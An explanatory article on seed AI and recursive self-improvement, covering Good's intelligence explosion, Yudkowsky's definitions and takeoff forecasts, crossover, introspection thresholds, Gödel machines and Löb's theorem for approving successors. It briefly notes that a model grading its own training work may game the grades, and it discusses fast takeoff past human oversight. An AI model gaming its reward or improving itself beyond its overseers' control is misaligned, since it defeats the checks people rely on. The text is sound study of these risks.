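# Seed AI and the Threshold for Fast Recursive Self-Improvement

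## What a seed AI is

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence built to understand its own workings, change them, and use each improvement to help find the next. Its makers build a fairly weak system, and most of its growth then comes from its own work. This process of AI improving AI is called recursive self-improvement. Nobody has yet built a seed AI in the full sense, but companies already use AI in the research and engineering that produces better AI systems (AI R&D). Under certain conditions, a loop of this kind could run very fast.

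### From Good's argument to Yudkowsky's term

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the argument behind seed AI before the term "seed AI" existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

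An AI that can design a better machine does not necessarily start an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument assumes the process repeats, with a first AI building a second, the second building a third, and each being better at AI R&D than its maker. Even repetition is not enough, because if every step were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. Good's premises therefore support little more than the first step without a further assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts how Chalmers then argues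 by induction that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations lead to superintelligence.

Yampolskiy also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who had a similar idea about automata that build other automata. Von Neumann held that this process degenerates below a critical size, but that above it, if properly arranged, each machine can produce machines more complex than itself and the process can become explosive. Good's machine starts well above any such threshold because by definition it already outdoes every human, while a seed AI is meant to start much lower.

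The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a November 1999 mailing list post, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes clever enough to develop nanotechnology. He was replying to a list member who had scoffed at talk of seed AI becoming a "nemesis of humanity", and he wrote that he had invented the term and was certainly not worried about a nemesis himself. He later changed his mind. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that by 2022 he was publicly putting the chance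 that misaligned AI kills everyone at virtually 100%.

Three years later, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defined a seed AI more briefly as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Changing "capable of" to "designed for" means that a seed AI may now start out bad at all three. Self-understanding is the most demanding of them. An optimising compiler, a program that turns human-written code into faster machine instructions, can transform code without grasping what the code is for, and Yudkowsky did not count that as real understanding.

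Yudkowsky also warned that self-improvement is not a shortcut, because a seed AI can't usefully work on itself until its makers have given it some general intelligence. But it doesn't have to match humans at everything before it can start. Compilers already beat most programmers at low-level optimisation because they are fast and don't get bored, and he expected a young AI to find parts of its own design where it had similar advantages.

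### Learning, rewriting and improving

Much of what people call "self-improving" is ordinary learning, in which a program updates its stored values using a fixed method. A spam filter adjusts its word scores after every correction, but the rule for adjusting them stays the same. Similarly, training changes billions of numbers in a language model, while the training procedure remains as engineers wrote it.

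A program that can rewrite its own code cannot necessarily improve itself. Yampolskiy's examples are computer viruses that alter their code to evade detection software and programs that scramble their code to hinder reverse engineering. In both cases, the new code does the same job as the old.

When the changes do raise performance, Yampolskiy calls this weak self-improvement, and he expects the gains to stop. For example, an optimising compiler applied to its own source code might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second. After a few more passes, there would be no further gains. The compiler would run faster, but it would still look for the same kinds of inefficiency in the same way, so the extra speed alone would not help it find new ones.

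Recursive self-improvement requires each new version of a system to be better at designing the next one. Yampolskiy illustrates this with computer memory. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has will run better, but it has not become any better at improving itself. To count as recursively self-improving, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

Some real systems are hard to classify. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, consisted mostly of rules of thumb written as small pieces of code. Some of the rules rewrote other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called Eurisko in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, but noted that it lacked general intelligence and got its new rules largely by mutating old ones and discarding the results that crashed.

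Researchers also disagree about how much improvement the term requires. Yampolskiy expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns and make larger gains over time. By that standard, he described the idea in 2015 as purely theoretical. Ord uses the term far more broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, and cases where the gains quickly diminish. The broader usage has the practical advantage of leaving diminishing returns as a question to investigate rather than ruling them out by definition.

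### The parts of a present-day AI

The 1999 definition describes an AI as source code that the AI can read and rewrite. Only part of a present-day system fits that description.

Most of what a language model can do is stored in its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and neither people nor the model itself can read them the way a programmer reads a program. An AI with access to its own weights could overwrite any of them, but it would have little basis for choosing which ones to change to get better at mathematics, for example. Researchers have found ways to make small, targeted edits, but larger changes require training.

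The training code, by contrast, is ordinary software that sets the shape of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights. An AI that programs well can edit it as a human engineer would. An AI can also work on the training data (the text, images and practice problems the network learns from) by writing new examples, filtering out bad ones or grading answers. Neither kind of change affects the AI that makes it until somebody runs more training. Training a leading model from scratch uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

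An AI can get faster results by rewriting its scaffold, the program that gives a language model tools, memory and a work loop. It can make a change and test it within minutes, without retraining. This is quite literally the old picture of a program editing its own file. However, the model's weights don't change, and they limit how much a better scaffold can improve the model's performance.

Finally, an AI can help design new chips, but a factory still has to make them. It can get more out of existing chips much sooner by writing more efficient low-level code for them.

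Ord's examples of AI assisting AI R&D involve several of these parts. AI has found better algorithms for adjusting weights in training and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. It also helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them.

When an AI improves the training code and its developers use that code to train a model from scratch, the result is a new set of weights, and the old model is no more capable than before. The improvement happens across a series of models, each helping to build the next, inside a company that owns the chips and decides when to train. This doesn't look much like a single program rewriting itself. Ord reports that the leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of designing and building its successor.

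Yampolskiy had already asked what "self" refers to if each generation replaces most of the source code. He suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement" and describing the system as one that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. The new name fits today's models poorly because so much of the improvement is in the weights. The description fits better, except that a successor does not simply inherit its predecessor's goals, since training shapes them afresh in each model. Ord avoids the problem by counting both an AI that improves its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement.

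Yampolskiy also distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, from the indirect kind, in which humans and AI, or several AIs, make them together. Development at AI companies is indirect, and Yampolskiy doubted that it should be called "self"-improvement at all as long as the human scientists remained unenhanced. That is a fair point about terminology, but the speed of progress depends on whether each model makes its successor arrive sooner or turn out better than it otherwise would have.

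### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is fast when it takes days to months and slow when it takes years or longer. Writers have put the boundary in different places. In 2001 Yudkowsky reserved "hard takeoff" for a passage lasting hours, days or at most weeks, and listed "months or years" under slow takeoff. "Foom" is slang for a fast takeoff, familiar from a 2008 online debate in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly.

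Yudkowsky gave two reasons for planning around a hard takeoff. The first was that a designer of safe AI should be cautious in the way an engineer is, and prepare for the fastest takeoff. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume that few cars will come, but the bridge's engineer should assume ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. The second reason was that he thought an extremely rapid takeoff was also the most likely kind, though the argument from caution can hold even if he was wrong about that.

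Yudkowsky's early forecasts of when a takeoff would start were wrong, though that is a separate question from how long a takeoff would last. Garfinkel traces the best known of these forecasts to 2001 and quotes its prediction that the institute's "final-stage AI will reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020", most probably around 2008 or 2010. Transhumanity meant intelligence beyond the human level, and the AI was the seed AI that Yudkowsky's small team intended to build. The original text called the dates only a guess.

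*The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy from those years for getting a seed AI built, sets a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. It describes 2010 as the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies, and explicitly not as the most likely date. A mailing-list post from early 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, apparently also his, is less guarded. It answers a complaint that the date kept moving closer, from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. The post acknowledges that the range still went up to 2020, but calls 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

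By the end of 2020, no AI from the institute or anyone else had passed the human level. Garfinkel counts the forecast as a clear miss. He adds that the institute's technical work of the period, which included plans for a new programming language in which to write the seed AI, does not seem to have helped later AI development much. He acknowledges that his selection is one-sided, because he went looking for bad predictions, and that Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003.

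The missed prediction counts against the route Yudkowsky had in mind more than against the self-improvement loop itself. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he still pictured a small team with some deep new insights, working in a basement on an AI "smart enough to reprogram itself". Garfinkel objects that progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, and that Yudkowsky's picture owed a lot to an era when people expected to write an AI by hand. In the 1999 definition, hardware appears only as a limit at the very end of the process, but for a line of trained models it is part of the cost of every generation.

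## How a seed AI is meant to improve itself

Yudkowsky described how the self-improvement loop would work in the last part of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He assumed that a program with some general intelligence already existed, and asked what would happen once it could work on its own code. The answer depends on which parts of the system its improvements affect.

### The improver and the content

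In Yudkowsky's account, any process that builds on its own gains has an improver and a content base, which is the material the improver works on. In human evolution, natural selection worked on our ancestors' genes, and in human culture, brains work on knowledge. Both processes accelerated because gains in the content made further gains easier, much as knowing arithmetic makes it easier to learn algebra. But natural selection didn't get any better at its work while it was shaping the brain, and the brain has hardly changed since culture began to develop quickly. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving.

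"Weak" self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense can continue for a long time. Human knowledge, one of his two examples, has grown exponentially while human brains have stayed roughly the same. In Yampolskiy's "weak self-improvement", by contrast, the gains soon run out.

A strongly self-improving process improves whatever is making the improvements. If an AI improves the procedure it uses to look for better code, its next search will be better. Yudkowsky knew of no process in nature that works this way. He warned against using the history of culture to predict how fast a seed AI would improve, because culture started with a powerful improver that stayed the same, while a seed AI would start with a very weak one that got better. The AI's growth could be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later.

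### How one gain leads to another

If programmers write the routine an AI uses to search its memory, that routine stays the same until a programmer changes it, however much the rest of the AI improves. Once the AI has rewritten the routine itself, anything that makes the AI more capable also makes it better able to improve the routine. For example, if the programmers later improve the AI's planning, the AI can go back and write a better memory search. Yudkowsky called this self-encapsulation.

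The chain of improvements can easily stop there, because a better memory search might not help the AI find anything else to improve. Yudkowsky expected such secondary gains to be small compared with the programmers' own work as long as the AI had rewritten only a few small components. These gains should matter more as the AI takes over more of its design and reaches deeper parts.

Yudkowsky used "deeper parts" to mean the lower layers of a mind. The lowest layer consists of computational subsystems, which give rise to general talents. These combine with acquired expertise to produce skill in a particular field, such as programming. Human programmers gain expertise from the programs they write, but they can't use their skill to rewire the neurons that do the learning. A seed AI could use its programming skill to change these lower layers. It could apply deliberate reasoning to processes that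 are automatic in people, such as forming the core of a new concept, and it could eventually rewrite the subsystems themselves. Yudkowsky expected each lower layer to require more intelligence to change than the one above it.

Some critics had objected that an intelligence can't modify itself because doing so would be circular. He answered that they were treating intelligence as a single opaque thing. An AI never has to take on "improving itself" as one task. When it works on its memory search, for example, it has an ordinary programming problem, which is to make one routine faster or its results more useful.

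### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might become a better programmer than its makers well before it matched their general ability. He thought humans are poor programmers because evolution did not prepare us for the work. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to paint a picture one pixel at a time.

His remedy was to give the AI a sense for code, which he called a codic modality. Human vision turns raw signals into edges, shapes and objects before any conscious reasoning starts. A codic modality would do the same for programs, so the AI would perceive the structure of code as directly as people perceive a face. He suggested it might cover the language the AI was written in, the procedures it used internally and the machine code of its hardware.

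Language models did become strong programmers before they matched humans at everything. They learned from large amounts of human-written code and from practice on problems with checkable answers, rather than through a specially designed sense for code. Their programming skill also applies to less of their own system than Yudkowsky had in mind, because he pictured an AI whose mind was made of code rather than weights.

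### The stages

A seed AI could be advanced in one respect and still weak in another, so Yudkowsky set out separate scales. Three of the scales have four stages each, which he called epochs.

| Stage | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Human and AI shares of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes code but not the algorithm, like an optimising compiler | Applies a fixed set of routines until nothing is left for them to do | The AI adds no more than an ordinary compiler would |
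| 2 | Changes algorithms in line with simple ideas of what the code is for | Finds more by searching longer, but steady gains take exponentially more computing power | The AI improves a handful of components without noticeably speeding up the project |
| 3 | Can invent algorithms and test them against simple measures of usefulness | Rarely runs out of possible improvements, but only the programmers' advances open up new kinds | The AI does a significant part of the work, but progress depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity |
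| 4 | Can connect an understanding of intelligence to its own thinking, code and stored data, and add new processes that contribute to it | Sometimes makes itself smart enough to find new kinds of improvement | The AI and the programmers make similar improvements, but the programmers are better at it or have more working time |

The scale for understanding code measures which tasks an AI could attempt, not how well it would do them. An AI that can invent new algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers do.

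Another scale, for overall intelligence, runs from tools through "prehuman" AI to "infrahuman" AI, whose intelligence is humanlike but substantially inferior. All these scales stop short of the human level. Yudkowsky acknowledged this gap, explaining that AI researchers treated the subject as taboo. The obvious next stages are an AI that contributes as much as its programmers, then one that contributes more, then one that keeps progressing without them.

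### The systems of 2026 on Yudkowsky's scales

Placing current AI systems on these scales takes some interpretation, and the placements that follow are not Yudkowsky's own.

Current AI best fits the third stage of understanding code, inventing and testing algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that no AI could work out for itself what two different implementations of a stack, a simple way of storing data, have in common. Language models can now do this easily. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic test scores them, have gone much further. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes how such systems discover algorithms that are then used in the infrastructure of AI development. The top stage would also require an AI to trace its own thinking down to its stored data, which in a language model means the weights.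 Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their own weights.

The placement on self-improvement depends on what counts as part of the system. Zhang and colleagues report in their review of experiments that when a language model revises its own answers or scaffold without human help, the gains usually level off quickly. That resembles the first two stages. A company that uses its models to help build their successors looks more like the third, in which the AI has plenty to work on but people supply the advances that open up new kinds of improvement. The next step is still ahead, according to a forecast that Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted in November. It predicts that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "will be able to discover compute multipliers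 entirely by itself", meaning methods that get more out of the same computing power.

The human and AI shares are the hardest to judge because the easiest measure to find is the amount of code. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to Fortune (2026). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineers there were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The same essay, as quoted in BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, rated Claude's code "roughly at parity" with human code. If code were all that mattered, the AI's share would already be beyond the end of Yudkowsky's scale.

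His scale is about who produces the improvements, but somebody also has to decide what to try. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic named this skill, research taste, as one of the parts that remain hardest for AI. In one of the company's tests, a model saw the record of a research session up to the point where the researcher went wrong, then chose the next step. BeInCrypto reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. Since the researcher went wrong in every session tested, the result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general, but it does suggest that AI now does more than carry out other people's ideas. The work therefore seems to be between the third stage, where nearly all of the creativity is human, and the fourth, where people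 and AI make similar improvements but people are better at it.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a research organisation in which people, AI agents and automatic tests all take part can improve recursively without any one AI rewriting itself, but only if the gains from one cycle add to the organisation's capacity for the next. A larger AI share of the work is therefore not proof of a self-sustaining loop.

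### The ladder question

Yudkowsky's central question is whether an AI that has improved itself can then find enough new improvements to reach the next level. The size of an improvement matters less than what further improvements it makes possible. A compiler that makes itself 20% faster has made a large gain, but the extra speed doesn't help it find anything else to improve. A much smaller change that let an AI test a new kind of idea might lead to dozens of others. Yudkowsky compared this to dominoes, where the result depends on how the pieces are arranged, not on how hard someone pushes the first.

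The ability threshold for a seed AI is the point where it can keep improving itself without people. Below the threshold, the AI makes all the improvements it can find and then has to wait for help. For example, it might make its training code as efficient as it knows how, but need somebody else to supply a new theory of learning before it can improve further. Above the threshold, by the time the AI has made all the improvements it could find, it has become capable enough to find more.

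Yudkowsky (2001) planned three phases of development in *Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing list post from August of that year. Programmers would first build general intelligence, with the help of unintelligent self-modification in the style of Lenat's Eurisko. The AI would then apply its intelligence to its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. Finally, its makers would bring its design skills up to human level, or give it more hardware. He insisted that a hard takeoff starts only when the AI's improvement no longer needs significant human input and will not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. An AI can modify itself for a long time without reaching this point. He thought a hard takeoff would probably start well before the AI equalled a human overall, and advised designers of safe AI to allow for it in either of the first two phases.

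Yudkowsky said in 2002 that he had "no idea" where the threshold was, or how fast progress would be beyond it. The answers depend partly on which improvements remain and how hard they are to find, so testing an AI's present abilities isn't enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use data from early self-improvement to predict when the gains will level off and at what performance.

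He was more confident that the human level is not a natural stopping place. Humans are simply the first species on Earth clever enough to study intelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for all possible minds were exactly there. He added that if people can improve an AI until it matches them, it would be odd if that AI could never learn to do the same programming work. This second argument gives little attention to the difference between matching one person and matching many. An AI that matches one good programmer adds one programmer to the project, whereas building the AI took a whole research field.

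### Bostrom's crossover

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined crossover as the point beyond which an AI's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by the work of others. After crossover, a more capable AI puts more effort into improving itself, which makes it more capable again.

In *Superintelligence 6*, her 2014 reading guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace restated crossover as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is hardly any feedback. But if Google's products also drove its employees to work, planned their meals and organised their thoughts, a 10% improvement in everything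 might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached crossover.

The example helps put Anthropic's figures in context. Code is one input to a new model, which also needs inputs such as chips, electricity, training data, experiments and decisions about what to build. A company's AI could write all of the code and still supply well under half of what the next model needs.

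Bostrom argued that an AI project would reach crossover soon after reaching human level, because it would then attract much more money and talent. Grace was not persuaded, since many projects attract more investment without coming to supply as much of their own input as the rest of the world does. She compared two projects in a simple model, both starting at a tenth of the size of the world and growing at the same initial pace. The project that supplies all of its own inputs soon accelerates sharply, while the one that relies mostly on the world's help reaches crossover only once it is larger than the world.

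A system can pass the test for crossover and fail the ladder question, or the reverse. A compiler run repeatedly on its own source code does all of the work itself, so it is past crossover, but after a few passes there is nothing more for it to change. An AI that does a third of the work is well short of crossover, yet it may speed up its human colleagues enough for progress to accelerate. Crossover is a measure of how much the project still depends on people.

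### Hall's universality

Decades of failed attempts had persuaded many AI researchers that a program can't improve itself indefinitely. They used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the hope that one could. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether this limit applied to all possible programs or only to the ones people had tried. He used "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

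Universality requires more than the ability to build an equally intelligent mind. If humans built an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI could presumably build another at the same level, but neither achievement would imply that unlimited improvement was possible. A faster computer wouldn't imply it either, because a mind that can improve only up to a fixed limit would just reach that limit sooner.

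Hall found several reasons to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Eurisko and similar programs looked promising but then stopped making progress. Learning also involves a trade-off, because a program learns quickly by favouring some kinds of explanation over others, and it will miss whatever its biases exclude.

Hall thought the scientific community was the strongest evidence for universality. Individual scientists get stuck in their habits of thought, forget things and die, but science as a whole keeps replacing its basic ideas and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If a machine could emulate a scientist, enough of those machines could emulate the community. Hall concluded that universality is possible, and that the average person may be just below it. Unlimited self-improvement would then require a community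 of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than others feared.

However, his example of science supports a weaker conclusion than he drew from it. Science is weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense, because knowledge grows while the brains that produce it stay the same. The example shows that knowledge can keep growing for a very long time, but not that whatever produces it can keep improving.

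AI companies can now run many copies of a model at once, so numbers are no longer much of an obstacle to the community Hall called for. But he valued a community because its members have different biases and can explore different ideas, and copies of one model start with the same biases. He also wrongly expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming was one of the first professional skills that language models learned well.

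### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues instead place the threshold at an AI's ability to model itself. They start from von Neumann's idea of a critical size below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. His self-reproducing machine gets past this limit by carrying a blueprint of itself, which it both follows to build its offspring and copies. They propose that a self-improving AI similarly needs a description of itself that it can run to predict what it will do. They call this ability introspection, without making any claim about consciousness.

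Their construction relies on a standard result in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own complete source code. In the program they describe, the source code *e* goes through three steps to produce a successor *e′*:

*e′* = *M*(*V*(*f*<sub>T</sub>(*e*)))

First, *f*<sub>T</sub> simulates the program for at most *T* steps, since a simulation without a limit might never finish. Then *V* evaluates the result, and *M* uses the evaluation to write modified code. The modified program can repeat the process on itself.

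They prove that a finite series of modifications can turn any such program into any source code, including versions with a different method of modification. They also prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must have this kind of structure, with a working body, a full description of the body and an interpreter that can read the description.

The introspection threshold is a conjecture that recursive self-modification can continue without outside help only in a system that starts with this structure. Even if the conjecture is true, the structure doesn't guarantee progress. One of the paper's lemmas uses a program that steps through every possible string in one region of its code, eventually producing every variant, good and bad, without learning from any of them.

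Zhang and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The experiments they review conflict. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour, which suggests some private access to its own workings. Song and colleagues found that models could estimate a setting that controls how random their answers are, but could do so no better for themselves than for another system. Models are also unreliable at finding their own mistakes, and sometimes reinforce an error when asked to reflect.

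These weaknesses matter most for an AI that has to improve itself alone. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system below the threshold may still improve with outside support, and an AI company provides plenty of it. Its engineers can train a better model, test it and keep it, even though neither they nor the model can read the weights. A company's improvements could in principle compound without any of its models crossing the introspection threshold.

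### Starting from a weak system

Yudkowsky wrote of seed AI, "We cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core." An AI needs intelligence to understand complex designs, including its own, so the weaker it is, the smaller the parts it can improve. Its programmers would do almost all of the work in the early years, and they would have to give it small, well-defined tasks with clear measures of success. His text contradicts a popular definition on the online forum LessWrong, in which a seed AI starts with "a minimal intelligence" and rewrites itself over many iterations, without human help, until it matches or surpasses people.

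So far, language models have first acquired general abilities, by training on human writing under procedures that people designed, and only then become useful for improving AI. Self-improvement also still needs clear measures of success. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, training a model on its own output works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but gets worse results where nothing can check them. A model that grades its own work in training may learn to get high grades instead of improving.

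Yudkowsky allowed one exception. Evolution produced general intelligence without being intelligent itself, so an unintelligent process of self-modification could in theory do the same. He found this disturbing because he couldn't see how to give such a process any moral sense. It would also be a very slow way to start unless the process was far more efficient than evolution.

### Whether self-understanding gets harder

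As an AI becomes more intelligent, it may also become harder to understand, and that difficulty could grow faster than its intelligence. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Squirrels can't understand squirrel brains, and people have not managed to understand human ones. If the intelligence needed to understand a mind grows exponentially with the mind's complexity, an AI that can analyse itself completely at first could lose that ability by improving. Yampolskiy adds that a system which stored a complete model of itself would have no memory left for the results of its analysis.

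*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) quotes a related argument about science that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made in 2011. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and expected it to slow the study of cognition in particular.

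Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could modify itself into a program that can, the modification would be part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. But the argument works only if "able to solve" includes everything a program could do after any amount of redesign. In the ordinary sense, people often build things that outperform them. For example, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which its programmers could not have done.

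The Munchausen obstacle is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that an AI has to understand the whole of itself. Engineers routinely improve one part of a machine that no single person fully understands, and Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to work the same way. Improving present-day models depends even less on complete understanding. A new model can have many times more weights than the last without a correspondingly more complicated training program, so the part that an AI has to read and edit can stay manageable as the models become more capable. The remaining difficulty is that each gain may require more research than the one before, as the complexity brake implies. Self-improvement would then speed up only if the AI's abilities grew faster than the difficulty of the work.

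## Proving that a rewrite is an improvement

An AI that rewrites its own code needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. The strictest rule is to accept a change only after proving that it is an improvement. The AI doesn't have to test the change first, and it will never accept a harmful one as long as the assumptions behind its proofs are true. But many useful changes can't be proved to be improvements. An AI that follows this rule also runs into a problem in mathematical logic when it tries to approve a successor that reasons the way it does.

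### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a self-rewriting program that follows this rule. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be bad at it. The other is a proof searcher. The machine also has a list of axioms, the statements its proofs start from. They describe how the hardware carries out each instruction, the machine's starting code, what its makers know about the environment, and what counts as success.

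A utility function defines success. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, *T* is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value given the information the machine has.

The proof searcher runs through short programs that generate proofs. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is currently in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in. They also propose new code. The machine switches to this code only when a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

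*u*(switch to the new code now) > *u*(keep the current code and go on searching)

The new code may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function. But the machine evaluates every change by its current utility function, so it can't adopt an easier goal just to get a higher score.

Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal because the target theorem compares it with keeping the current code, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. If waiting had the higher expected utility, the theorem would be false, so a machine with sound axioms could not prove it and would not switch. But the switch is optimal only compared with waiting for this particular searcher, with these axioms, to find something else. A far better program may exist whose benefits the machine can't prove, or can't prove in the time it has.

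### A small rewrite

A hypothetical Gödel machine receives one unit of reward for every list it sorts. It has a billion steps left to run, and its sorting routine takes 1,000 steps per list. Its proof searcher, which runs on a separate processor, generates a candidate routine that takes 500 steps per list. Installing the new routine would interrupt sorting for 5,000 steps.

The machine first has to prove that the new routine sorts every list correctly and never takes more than 500 steps. It can prove both from the code and the hardware axioms, without test runs. The rest of the comparison looks like simple arithmetic. The old routine would sort 1,000,000 more lists before the machine's life ends, and the new one would sort 1,999,990.

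That is not yet the target theorem, because the old code might soon find an even better routine. Suppose the machine can also prove that its searcher needs at least a million steps to complete another proof, that no routine could sort a list in under 100 steps on this hardware, and that switching now would delay any later improvement by at most 5,000 steps. The machine could then lose at most 50 sorted lists to the delay. Over the next million steps, the new routine would sort 990 more lists than the old one, so the machine should switch whatever its searcher finds later.

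As this example shows, the machine only has to prove which choice is better, not how much reward it will eventually get. Schmidhuber makes the same point about doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which would almost certainly be worth the brief interruption.

### Löb's theorem

The sorting rewrite doesn't change how the machine reasons. Before an AI replaces its reasoning with something better, it needs to know that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that an AI can't even prove this about the reasoning it already uses.

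The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *S* be the formal system in which the AI reasons, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, and assume that *S* is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if *S* can prove "if *A* is provable in *S*, then *A*", then *S* can prove *A* itself. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves" and → means "implies":

If *S* ⊢ (Prov<sub>*S*</sub>(*A*) → *A*), then *S* ⊢ *A*.

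By Löb's theorem, if *S* is consistent, it can prove "if *A* is provable, then *A*" only for statements *A* that it can already prove. Taken together over every *A*, these statements say that *S* proves nothing false, but if *S* proved all of them, it would also prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *A*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that *S* proves "if *A* is provable, then *A*".

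1. If *L* is provable, then so is "if *L* is provable, then *A*", because the two are equivalent.
2. If *L* is provable, then *S* can also prove that *L* is provable, by checking the proof.
3. Together, these give a proof of *A*. So *S* can establish that if *L* is provable, *A* is provable.
4. By the assumption, *S* can go from "*A* is provable" to *A*. So it proves "if *L* is provable, then *A*".
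5. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *S* has now proved *L* and can prove that *L* is provable.
6. *A* follows from steps 4 and 5.

The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences like *L*.

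### Approving a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what Löb's theorem means for an AI that builds other AIs. They wanted "tiling" agents, which pass their way of making decisions on to their successors, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an AI runs a power grid and takes an action only if it has proved in *S* that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in *S*. Switching on the successor is itself an action, so the AI must first prove in *S* that doing so is safe.

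The AI can read the successor's code and prove from it that the successor will take an action only if *S* proves the action safe. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the AI must also prove that if *S* proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the AI can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

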